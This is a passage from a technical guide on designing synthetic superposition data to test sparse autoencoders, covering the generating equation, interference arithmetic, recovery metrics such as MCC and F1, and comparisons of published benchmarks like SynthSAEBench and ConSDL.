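# How to design synthetic superposition data for testing sparse autoencoders

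## What a synthetic test consists of and what its designer sets

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the larger network computes for one piece of input. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from the many it learns during training. Researchers hope that each learned direction corresponds to one property that the larger network represents, such as "this text is in French", so that a person can tell which properties are present.

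This hope rests on a working assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each property, or feature, as a direction in its activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space with D dimensions has at most D mutually perpendicular directions. A language model probably represents many more features than that, so some of their directions would have to overlap. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

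No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE found them. They use indirect measures instead, such as how accurately a simple classifier detects a known concept from a few of the SAE's hidden units. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures. At one setting, scores on two of them fell during training, so by those measures an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

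A synthetic test avoids the problem because its designer chooses the features. The designer computes artificial activations from them, trains an SAE on those activations alone and compares the learned directions with the chosen features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. A good score is weaker evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the settings are partly guesses, and real networks may contain structure that no designer has thought to include.

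### The generating equation

Most of these tests compute each artificial activation x from one equation:

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ + β + ε

The sum runs over all N planted features. Each term is a decision for the designer.

| Term | Meaning | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| fᵢ | direction of feature i, a vector of length 1 in D dimensions | N, D, and how the directions lie relative to one another |
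| bᵢ | 1 if feature i fires in this sample, otherwise 0 | each feature's firing probability, and whether features fire independently |
| cᵢ | strength of feature i when it fires | the distribution of strengths: its mean, its spread, and whether it allows negative values |
| β | constant offset, the same in every sample | its length, possibly zero |
| ε | random noise, new in every sample | its size, possibly zero |

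The designer fixes the directions and the offset once, while the other three terms change with every sample. The product bᵢcᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, which is zero when the feature does not fire. The set of directions is the dictionary, and N divided by D is the expansion ratio. The firing probabilities of all features sum to k, the average number of features active in a sample, also called the true L0.

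Doubling a direction and halving its coefficient gives the same data, so no method could tell the two versions apart. Fixing each direction's length at 1 removes this ambiguity, so cᵢ alone determines strength.

The equation is older than SAEs and comes from dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing that looks for a set of building blocks (the dictionary) from which each signal in a collection can be reproduced using only a few blocks. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proposed one of the field's best-known algorithms, which alternates between finding sparse coefficients for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary to fit the data better. The paper demonstrated the algorithm on both synthetic data and real images.

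*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies when a planted dictionary can be recovered, using the Bernoulli-Gaussian model for the coefficients. Each coefficient is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a biased coin flip that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The coin flip makes many coefficients exactly zero. A Laplace distribution almost never produces an exact zero, though it would otherwise have been the natural choice for the paper's method.

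Gribonval and Schnass proved that under this model the true dictionary is, with high probability, a local minimum of the cost they studied, provided that its directions overlap little enough. The number of samples required grows only slightly faster than the number of directions. However, the proof covers only noiseless data and dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. They left the overcomplete case, with more directions than dimensions, to "much harder research", and every superposition test concerns that case. Later work has derived recovery conditions for particular objectives and distributions, but according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), these do not provide a uniform guarantee for the SAE designs now in use. A designer therefore cannot use a theorem to determine how well an SAE should do on a given generator.

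Elhage and colleagues applied this way of thinking to neural networks in 2022 with their toy models of superposition, small trained networks that represent many sparse features in few dimensions. SAE researchers then began to compute activations directly from the equation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the Bernoulli-Gaussian model the standard synthetic setting in SAE research, and their own generator extends it in two relevant ways. It draws strengths from a Gaussian with a positive mean and negative values cut off, so a feature can be absent or present but never negative. It also allows the coin flips for different features to depend on each other.

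### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to work by hand shows what makes the data hard to read. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of the three feature directions have a cosine of −0.5. If there is no offset or noise and only feature 1 fires, with strength 2, the activation is x = (2, 0). The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of x with its direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1 for the three features. If strengths can never be negative, replacing the negative numbers with zero gives exactly the right strengths, (2, 0, 0).

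If features 1 and 2 fire together with strengths 2 and 1, the activation is x = 2f₁ + f₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the three dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Removing the negative value leaves a reading of 1.5 for feature 1, which is too low, and 0 for feature 2, which wrongly implies that feature 2 is absent.

The general form of the error follows from taking the dot product of fᵢ with the generating equation. Writing aᵢ for the coefficient bᵢcᵢ,

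fᵢ·x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ) + fᵢ·(β + ε)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the quantity wanted. The sum is interference: every other active feature adds its own strength multiplied by its overlap with fᵢ. Interference is present even when the designer sets ε to zero, so a "noiseless" test with overlapping directions still contains errors that look like noise to a simple reader.

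Infinitely many combinations of the three features produce x = (1.5, 0.87). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged. For example, (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) all give the same activation. If strengths can be negative, three combinations use just two features, namely (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2), so sparsity is not enough to identify the true one. If strengths cannot be negative, only the true combination, (2, 1, 0), has two active features. The choice of distribution for cᵢ can therefore determine whether sparsity identifies the true combination, even when the directions stay the same.

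But the SAE also has to learn the directions, and equal strengths can make that harder. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly −f₃. An SAE could reproduce this sample with one learned direction, although two features produced it. If the pair often fires together, a training objective that rewards sparsity favours the merged direction. When all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, and as Shi and colleagues note, no method can distinguish that sample from one with no active features.

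How often such collisions happen depends on the firing probability. If each of the three features fires independently with probability 0.1, two or more fire together in 2.8% of samples, compared with 21.6% at probability 0.3. A larger test has thousands of features with much smaller overlaps, so its errors come from sums of many small terms, but they depend on the same quantities.

### The autoencoder under test

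An SAE with L hidden units, called latents, consists of two equations:

z = σ(E(x − d) + e)

x̂ = Wz + d

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts an offset d from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix E, adds a second offset e, and applies a function σ that sets most of the L values to zero. The resulting list, z, holds the latents' values for this sample. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each column of W by its latent's value and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Column wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, the SAE's estimate of some feature direction. Training adjusts E, W, d and e to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping z sparse. Many training recipes add a loss term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

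The variants differ mostly in how they make z sparse:

- The original ReLU design sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which also shrinks values that ought to stay large.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values in each sample and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of samples, so the average number of active latents is fixed while single samples may use more or fewer.
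- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and outputs zero below it.
- Matryoshka SAEs train several nested portions of the latents at once, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own, and this pushes general features into the first portion.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder: they take the decoder direction that fits the activation best, subtract its contribution, and repeat the step on what remains.

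The designer must also choose L, the number of latents. In a real application there are almost certainly fewer latents than true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their benchmark of 16,384 planted features. A test with L equal to N is easier because one latent is available for each feature.

### The scores and what they can miss

The oldest and simplest score looks only at the reconstruction. Explained variance is

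1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − ‖E x‖²)

where E stands here for the average over samples. It equals 1 when the SAE reproduces every activation perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always returning the mean activation. It requires no knowledge of the features, which is why researchers can compute it on language models too.

Explained variance can also be high when the features are wrong, for the same reason. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE with four latents pointing right, left, up and down reconstructs every possible activation exactly, with at most two latents active. Its explained variance is 1, but it lacks two of the three planted directions. The same thing happens at larger scale. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about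 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any decoder direction. Explained variance also weights features by how much they contribute to the total variance, so an SAE can miss many rare features with almost no drop in explained variance.

Scores of recovery compare directions instead. The most direct one takes each true feature, finds the decoder direction closest to it, and averages the results:

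best cosine = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |wⱼ·fᵢ|

with all directions scaled to length 1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of this kind as mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS. The name is easy to confuse with the mean maximum cosine of the dictionary, which measures how much the true features overlap with each other and involves no SAE. Some researchers report the share of features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, in place of the average.

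This formula allows one latent to serve several features. If an SAE merges two perpendicular features into a single direction halfway between them, that direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both features score 0.71 although the SAE cannot distinguish them. The formula also doesn't penalize surplus latents, and each extra latent is another chance of a lucky match. Lucky matches can be close when there are few dimensions. The four-latent SAE above, which learned nothing about the features beyond the plane they lie in, has a best cosine of 0.91. A designer who uses this score needs to compare it with the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

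The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) closes the first gap by allowing each latent and each feature to appear in at most one pair. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the highest total, and the score is

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ·fᵢ|, summed over the matched pairs

Despite its name, the metric is an average of cosines. The pairing is necessary because an SAE learns its directions in an arbitrary order, so comparing the first latent with the first feature would be meaningless. Gribonval and Schnass described this ambiguity and a second one, of sign. Flipping the signs of both a direction and its coefficient leaves the data unchanged, so the formula takes the absolute value of each cosine.

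The absolute value made sense for coefficients that are as often negative as positive. When strengths and latents are never negative, the sign is no longer arbitrary, and ignoring it can give a wrong latent a high score. In the worked example, the merged latent points along −f₃, so its absolute cosine with feature 3 is 1, a perfect match, even though it fires when features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is not. A designer who uses non-negative strengths can drop the absolute value, or at least check how many matched cosines are negative.

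MCC also leaves out unmatched features. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, it averages over 4,096 matched pairs and ignores the other 12,288 features. The average also doesn't show how much the cosines vary between pairs. An MCC of 0.75 could describe an SAE in which three quarters of the latents are nearly perfect and the rest nearly useless, or one in which every latent is about 41 degrees off. These failures have different causes, so the distribution of matched cosines is worth plotting.

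Best cosine and MCC share a more basic limitation, which is that they measure only the decoder and not when a latent fires. One of the reference SAEs in Chanin's audit had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Shuffling keeps the same set of directions, so MCC doesn't change, even though each latent now fires for the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues summarise a less artificial case from a toy experiment by Bal. Among 22 features matched with a cosine above 0.90, a well-trained SAE had 2 whose latent never fired when the feature was present, and a degraded SAE had up to 17.

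Firing calls for its own score, and F1 is the usual one. It treats each latent as a detector of the feature that its decoder direction matches best. The latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero. Precision is the share of its firings in which the feature really was active, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fired, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

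Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires in 120 samples, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. Accuracy would be useless because a latent that never fires would be right in 99% of samples. The SAE's overall score is the average over its latents.

F1 can expose failures that a good reconstruction hides. In the benchmark results listed in Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation, Matching Pursuit SAEs have the highest explained variance of the five designs and the lowest F1. But because F1 is averaged over latents, a feature that no latent matches never lowers the average, and ten latents that all detect the same feature well would all score well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report uniqueness, the number of different features that appear as some latent's best match, divided by the number of latents. F1 also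 depends on the cut-off at zero, so a latent that responds faintly to interference in many samples produces many false positives, even if its values on the true feature are ten times larger.

F1 also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fires at exactly the right moments but at half the correct value has an F1 of 1. This error is common in SAEs with an L1 penalty and is visible in the reconstruction. Decode Research measures it as shrinkage, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input. Values below 1 indicate that the SAE systematically underestimates the input's length.

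A designer also has to choose how sparse the SAE should be before comparing any of these numbers. Raising the SAE's L0 tends to increase recall and reduce precision. Chanin found that the scores for directions and for firing are best at different L0 values, so two designers who train on identical data but report different scores could recommend different L0s.

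## Choosing the number of features, dimensions and active features

The first numbers to fix are the number of features (N), dimensions (D) and active features (k). The error in reading a feature from an activation depends on k and D, while a larger N makes a test harder in other ways. The expansion ratio, N/D, therefore does not measure this error, although researchers often use it to summarise the amount of superposition in a test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, presents its ratio of 32 as more demanding than the ratio of about 2 in earlier synthetic tests.

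### How large the interference is

The dot product of an activation with fᵢ equals the coefficient aᵢ plus the interference, Σ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ), summed over the other features. Suppose all directions are drawn at random and every active feature has a coefficient of 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change any dot product, so we can place fᵢ along the first axis, which makes fᵢ·fⱼ the first coordinate of fⱼ. The squares of the D coordinates of fⱼ add up to 1, and they all have the same mean because the direction is random, so each squared coordinate is 1/D on average. The coordinate's distribution is symmetric about zero, so its mean is zero.

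Each active feature therefore adds an error with mean 0 and variance 1/D. The errors from different features are independent, so their variances add up. With k active features,

standard deviation of the interference ≈ √(k/D)

N is not in the formula because inactive features add no interference. With k = 20 and D = 100, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.45. In about two thirds of samples, a plain dot product gives a value between 0.55 and 1.45 for a feature of strength 1, and between −0.45 and 0.45 for an inactive feature. Halving the interference requires four times as many dimensions or a quarter as many active features.

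If strengths vary, k times the mean squared strength replaces k in the formula. This often makes little difference. For strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2, the interference relative to the mean strength is only 2% higher. Variation in the number of active features matters more. When many rare features fire independently, that number has a standard deviation of about √k. A generator with k = 20 produces 29 or more active features in about 3% of samples, and with 29 the interference is 0.54.

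The formula describes a plain dot product, and a trained linear reader can do better. If a few frequent features cause much of the interference, the reader can tilt its direction away from them. Tilting gains little when all features fire equally often in random directions, because interference then comes about equally from every direction. Tilting may be one reason supervised classifiers do so well on SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic-regression probes, which are linear, on the true labels for the benchmark's 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

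### What the number of features changes

A larger N means more features that a reader can wrongly report as present. Suppose a reader reports a feature whenever its dot product exceeds 0.5. The chance that an absent feature crosses this threshold depends only on √(k/D), so the expected number of false reports grows in proportion to the number of absent features, N − k. With k = 60 and D = 768, the chance is about 3.7% if the interference is roughly normally distributed. A dictionary of 3,072 features then gives about 111 false reports per sample, and one of 12,288 gives about 450, compared with only 60 features that are present.

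Raising the threshold removes false reports quickly, because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. The largest of N such errors is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. To keep that error below 1, the strength of a real feature, D must exceed about 2k ln N. The required D therefore grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of N. This is a rough minimum for a one-pass reader, since interference also lowers some of the true readings.

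N also determines how much there is to learn. Each feature's direction consists of D numbers, so in 768 dimensions a dictionary of 3,072 features contains 2.4 million numbers and one of 12,288 features contains 9.4 million.

A larger N also leaves fewer examples of each feature. If all features fire equally often, each fires with probability k/N, so a set of S samples contains about Sk/N firings of each. Quadrupling N with k and S fixed cuts the firings per feature to a quarter. Keeping the firing probability fixed instead would quadruple k and double the interference. Varying N without changing the firings per feature or the interference requires keeping k fixed and increasing S in proportion to N.

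A calculation indicates how many firings are enough in principle. Suppose we know which n samples contain feature i, at strength 1, and we average their activations after subtracting the overall mean. The contributions of the other features partly cancel, leaving an error of length about √(k/n), so the average has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + k/n) with the true direction. For k = 60 and n = 6,000, that is 0.995. The direction can therefore be easy to estimate from many samples even when interference makes it hard to tell whether any one sample contains the feature. An SAE has a harder task because it must infer which samples contain the feature while learning the direction.

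Data take longer to generate as N grows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured about 600,000 samples per second on one H100 GPU for generators with fewer than 1,000 features, 300,000 per second with 16,384 features and 7,000 per second with about a million. At 7,000 per second, 100 million samples take about four hours. They chose 16,384 features for their benchmark as a compromise.

### A yardstick from compressed sensing

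Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how few measurements are enough to recover a sparse vector. In a superposition test, the sparse vector is the list of N coefficients, and the D entries of the activation are the measurements. One standard method, L1 recovery, finds the list of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that reproduce the activation exactly.

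Chandrasekaran, Recht, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, gave a bound on the number of measurements this method needs. If the dictionary is random and known, then about

2k ln(N/k) + 1.25k

dimensions suffice for L1 recovery to return the true coefficients with high probability. The formula makes the roles of N and k easy to compare. With N = 3,072 and k = 60 it gives 547 dimensions. Quadrupling N raises this to 714, while merely doubling k raises it to 928.

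The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so another method might still succeed with fewer dimensions, especially one that uses the fact that strengths are never negative. The guarantee is for activations without noise and for a method that solves an optimization problem for each sample, whereas most SAEs compute their latents in a single pass.

More importantly, the yardstick applies to estimating the coefficients when the dictionary is known. An SAE has to learn the dictionary too, and the guarantees for that problem require more. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as showing that a method that alternates between estimating coefficients and updating the dictionary can recover both if it has enough samples and starts close to the true dictionary. An SAE that starts from random directions does not start close enough.

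### Four published settings

Choi and colleagues compare SAEs with their own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), on dictionaries of four sizes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports on a smaller test, MAIS-O43. This open problem, from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, fixes the generator, the SAE and the definition of success in advance. The table compares these two settings with the standard SynthSAEBench configuration and with the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, from *Sanity Checks*. The last two columns are calculated from the published N, D and k, assuming random directions and equal strengths, so they are only approximate for SynthSAEBench.

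| Setting | N | D | k | N/D | Interference, √(k/D) | Yardstick, in dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 32 | 0.45 | 228 |
| SynthSAEBench-16k, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 21 | 0.21 | 463 |
| ConSDL tests, Choi and colleagues | 3,072 to 12,288 | 768 | 60 | 4 to 16 | 0.28 | 547 to 714 |
| MAIS-O43, Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.35 | 65 |

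These tests rank differently by expansion ratio than by interference. SynthSAEBench has five times the expansion ratio of MAIS-O43 but much less interference. *Sanity Checks* has less than half the number of dimensions that the yardstick gives, MAIS-O43 has almost exactly that number, and the other two have more.

SynthSAEBench also differs from the other settings in how many complications it includes besides overlap. Its full configuration is as follows.

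| Part of the generator | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|
| Directions | random, then 100 optimization steps that reduce their overlaps; mean maximum cosine about 0.15 |
| Constant offset | random direction, length 0.5 |
| Firing probabilities | a power law with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Strengths | means from 5.0 down to 4.0, with a different spread for each feature |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees covering 10,880 features; a child fires only when its parent does, and children of the same parent never fire together |
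| Correlation | weak random correlations between features, in addition to the hierarchy |
| Recommended SAE | 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million samples |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of the activations, 28, to one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They also estimate that a billion features in a model with roughly 2,000 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2b, would produce about the same mean maximum cosine, 0.15. This cosine measures overlap between pairs of features, while total interference also depends on how many features are active. By the formula above, a model with 2,048 dimensions would need about 91 active features of equal strength to match the benchmark's interference with 34. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, and copying the benchmark's overlap does not by itself copy its interference.

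### When the yardstick and the outcome disagree

*Sanity Checks* falls furthest short of the yardstick, but when all features fired equally often, a TopK SAE still recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. A Matryoshka SAE failed, like the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs described earlier, although all four SAEs had a target L0 equal to the true one. The paper attributes the success of TopK to its strict limit on active latents in every sample, which leaves training less room to find another representation. The result shows that an SAE can learn the directions even where the yardstick does not guarantee exact coefficients. This fits the averaging argument above, since an SAE can use thousands of samples to learn a direction but only one to estimate a coefficient.

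In MAIS-O43, by contrast, Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and none recovered the dictionary. Recovery required each of the 256 features to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and most of the SAEs fell far short of this. The median feature's best cosine with any latent averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.35 for the closest of 256 random directions. The SAEs still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly.

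A lack of dimensions does not convincingly explain the SAEs' failure. MAIS-O43 varies how many features fire only when a parent feature does, and k falls as more features are nested this way. The SAEs also failed when half of the pairs were nested, which lowered k to about 6 and the yardstick to about 53 dimensions, within the 64 available.

The SAEs' own high L0 is a more likely cause. In the runs with 256 latents, between about 75 and 123 latents were active on average, judging by the reported densities. This is more than the 64 dimensions of the space, while at most 8 features were active. With 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, it is almost always possible to write any activation exactly as a non-negative combination of 64 or fewer of them. An SAE that uses more than 64 latents per sample can therefore reconstruct the data without finding the features, and the penalties in the protocol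 were too weak to force it to use fewer. Plascencia's list of possible explanations includes the plain L1 design, the strict success criterion, and a higher number of active features than in many toy tests.

The ConSDL tests support this reading. At the same expansion ratio of 4, Choi and colleagues chose the penalty of their ReLU SAEs so that about 67 latents were active, close to the true 60 and far below the 768 dimensions. The mean cosine was 0.98. The two experiments also differ in interference and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of L0. It still suggests that in small tests D should be much larger than k, and that the designer should check that the SAE's L0 stays well below D. This is hard to achieve with 64 dimensions.

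### What happens as the dictionary grows

The clearest published sweep of N comes from the ConSDL experiments, in which Choi and colleagues raised N from 3,072 to 12,288. They kept D at 768 and k at 60, so the interference stayed at 0.28. They drew the directions at random and let features fire independently. They also varied how unequal the firing probabilities were, but the results here come from the runs with equal probabilities. Each SAE had N latents and trained for five epochs on a fixed pool of 1 million samples.

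For TopK, Choi and colleagues tried L0 values of 60, 90 and 120 and reported the best result for each setting. The mean cosine in the table is the MCC defined earlier, but they use "MCC" for the correlation between true and estimated coefficients. The values in the firings and yardstick columns come from arithmetic.

| N | N/D | Firings per feature in the pool | Yardstick | TopK, mean cosine | ReLU, mean cosine |
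|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 19,500 | 547 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 9,800 | 630 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 12 | 6,500 | 679 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 4,900 | 714 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The decline is steep, even though the interference is constant and the yardstick never reaches 768. At the largest size, the TopK SAE had learned almost nothing about the features, since the closest of 12,288 random directions would already have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given feature. The SAE still explained 40% of the variance. TopK also failed earlier than ReLU. *Sanity Checks* might suggest the opposite, since TopK was the only design that succeeded there.

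ConSDL itself recovered the dictionary and the coefficients almost perfectly at all four sizes. It has no encoder, and each training step has three parts:

1. For every activation, an iterative algorithm searches for non-negative coefficients that reconstruct it with the current dictionary. A penalty on their sum keeps most of them at zero. This is per-sample sparse coding.
2. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain, so the method adjusts their values again without it, leaving the others at zero.
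3. With the coefficients held fixed, the method updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes apart directions that are very similar and active in the same sample.

This is slower than a single encoder pass. On Pythia-160m activations at an expansion ratio of 16, ConSDL took about ten times as long to train per token as a TopK SAE.

### Whether the SAEs had enough data

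The sweep kept the pool at 1 million samples, so quadrupling N also cut the number of firings per feature to a quarter. The larger SAEs could therefore have failed because of the size of the dictionary or because they had too few examples.

ConSDL's success rules out the version of the second explanation in which the data contain too little information to identify the directions. ConSDL found the features from a pool of the same size, with 4,900 firings per feature. The averaging calculation is consistent with this, giving a cosine of 0.994 for that many firings if we know which samples they are in.

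An SAE could still need more training to extract the same information. Five passes in batches of 128 give about 39,000 updates on 5 million samples, counting repeats. The recommended training for SynthSAEBench uses 200 million samples and about 195,000 updates. Even a feature with the benchmark's lowest base probability, 0.0005, would fire about 100,000 times during that training, compared with about 24,000 times for each feature in the largest ConSDL test. Choi and colleagues chose five epochs to make insufficient training a less likely cause of failure, but they used only one training length, so we can't tell from their results whether more training would help.

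There is some evidence that the problem is not simply too little training. ReLU and TopK SAEs had the same training budget at N = 9,216, but one reached a cosine of 0.78 while the other stayed at 0.23, so any shortage must have affected the two designs very differently. In MAIS-O43, Plascencia doubled the number of updates from 200,000 to 400,000 in the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, and the median best cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. But those SAEs had reached a stable solution with far too many active latents, and a TopK SAE with the correct L0 may not have done the same.

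The absolute size of the dictionary may affect whether TopK succeeds. TopK succeeded with 3,200 features in *Sanity Checks* and 3,072 in the ConSDL tests, despite very different interference and expansion ratios, but failed with 9,216. Two successes at similar sizes are weak evidence, since the training procedures also differed. A direct test would repeat the largest ConSDL setting with 4 million samples, so that each feature fires as many times per pass as in the smallest setting. If recovery improved, the original failure was at least partly due to the training budget. Until someone runs such a test, a designer who increases N should also increase the number of samples and check whether the scores are still rising when training ends.

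### What happens as the dimensions shrink

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead varied D from 256 to 1,536 and kept the other SynthSAEBench settings fixed. By the formula for random directions, the interference falls from 0.36 at 256 dimensions to 0.15 at 1,536, and the expansion ratio falls from 64 to 11. They trained every SAE at an L0 of 25 and used more samples for larger D, because SAEs with more dimensions have more parameters. The tests with the most interference therefore had the least training data, with about 103 million samples at 256 dimensions and 303 million at 1,536.

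For most SAE designs, explained variance fell as overlap increased. For Matching Pursuit SAEs, it rose while MCC and F1 fell. Someone who measured only reconstruction would have wrongly concluded that these SAEs performed better on data with more overlap.

A likely explanation is geometric. At each step, Matching Pursuit picks the decoder direction that best fits what remains of the input, and in a space with few dimensions some direction always fits reasonably well. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.23 with it in 256 dimensions but only 0.09 in 1,536. Even if the directions were unrelated to any feature, the first pick would remove about 5% of the squared length in the smaller space and less than 1% in the larger one, and these reductions add up over 25 picks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as overfitting to superposition noise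 and suggest that a more flexible encoder makes it easier.

They saw a related pattern when they lowered all firing probabilities together, which reduces k, and lowered the SAEs' L0 in proportion. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance at higher L0, while the other designs did not. This is consistent with the sweep of dimensions, because raising k and lowering D both increase k/D. However, a higher L0 also means the SAE uses more latents per sample, which could improve reconstruction by itself.

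Matching Pursuit does not always go wrong in this way. In Choi and colleagues' tests with equal firing probabilities, it reached a mean cosine of 0.99 with both 3,072 and 6,144 features, better than TopK or ReLU. Interference in those tests was 0.28, higher than in the standard SynthSAEBench configuration. ConSDL, which also finds coefficients more flexibly than an ordinary encoder, recovered the features almost perfectly. A flexible encoder therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

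The two sets of tests also differ in other ways. SynthSAEBench has correlated and hierarchical features, gives the SAE only a quarter as many latents as features, and uses very unequal firing probabilities. Unequal firing alone can lower scores, since Matching Pursuit's mean cosine in the smallest ConSDL test dropped to 0.25 under one unequal distribution. To measure how much of the SynthSAEBench pattern comes from overlap, a designer could repeat the sweep of dimensions with independent features, equal firing probabilities and as many latents as features, then restore the other conditions one at a time.

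## Choosing the feature directions: random or geometrically arranged

The interference formula √(k/D) assumes random directions, which most published tests use. A designer can also choose the directions deliberately. Two dictionaries with the same N, D and average overlap can differ in how close the nearest features are, whether overlaps are positive or negative, and which features overlap.

### Random directions

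Dividing a vector of D independent standard normal samples by its length gives a random direction, with every direction equally likely. Sampling the numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 instead would favour directions that point toward the corners of a cube.

The squared cosine between two random directions in D dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (D−1)/2) distribution, because it is distributed like one squared standard normal variable divided by the sum of D independent ones, including itself. Its mean is 1/D, which is the 1/D in the interference formula. The cosine therefore has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1/√D, and for large D it is close to normally distributed. In 768 dimensions, the typical size is 0.036, and about 95% of pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07.

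Random directions overlap much more in a small space. In 10 dimensions about 12% of pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.5, and in three dimensions half of them do. A designer who draws a small dictionary at random should therefore check its cosines before using it, or repeat the test with several dictionaries.

### How close the nearest feature is

The typical cosine describes an average pair. To describe close pairs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the mean maximum cosine, which takes each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averages these values over the dictionary. For random directions it follows from the Beta distribution. If F is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine, the chance that all N − 1 other features have an absolute cosine of at most x with a given feature is

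F(x²)^(N−1)

and the mean of this distribution is the expected mean maximum cosine. For the 16,384 features and 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench it is 0.149, which agrees with the 0.15 that the paper reports.

The paper also gives a shortcut, √(ln N / D), which yields only 0.11. The usual formula for the largest of many normal draws, √(2 ln N / D), yields 0.16. We can tell which is closer by counting how many other features should exceed each value.

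| Formula | Value for N = 16,384 and D = 768 | Expected number of other features with a larger absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln N / D) | 0.112 | 30 |
| Exact distribution | 0.149 | 0.6 |
| √(2 ln N / D) | 0.159 | 0.16 |

A value that 30 other features exceed can't be the typical maximum. The shortcut is too low because it lacks a factor of 2. Measured in standard deviations, the expected number of features beyond a distance t is approximately

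N √(2/π) e^(−t²/2) / t

The nearest neighbour lies roughly where this number is 1. Keeping only N and the exponential gives t = √(2 ln N) = 4.4, and dividing by √768 gives the 0.159 in the table. The remaining factor, √(2/π)/t, is about 0.2 at this t, so values this far from zero are about five times rarer than the exponential alone implies. This lowers the average maximum to about 4.1 standard deviations, or 0.149.

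The error matters when a designer uses the shortcut to choose D for a target overlap. For a mean maximum cosine of 0.15 with 16,384 features, the shortcut gives 431 dimensions, but the real value there would be about 0.20. The shortcut does correctly show that overlap falls in proportion to 1/√D and rises very slowly with N. In 768 dimensions, a hundred times as many features would raise the mean maximum cosine only from 0.15 to 0.18.

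### Pushing the directions apart

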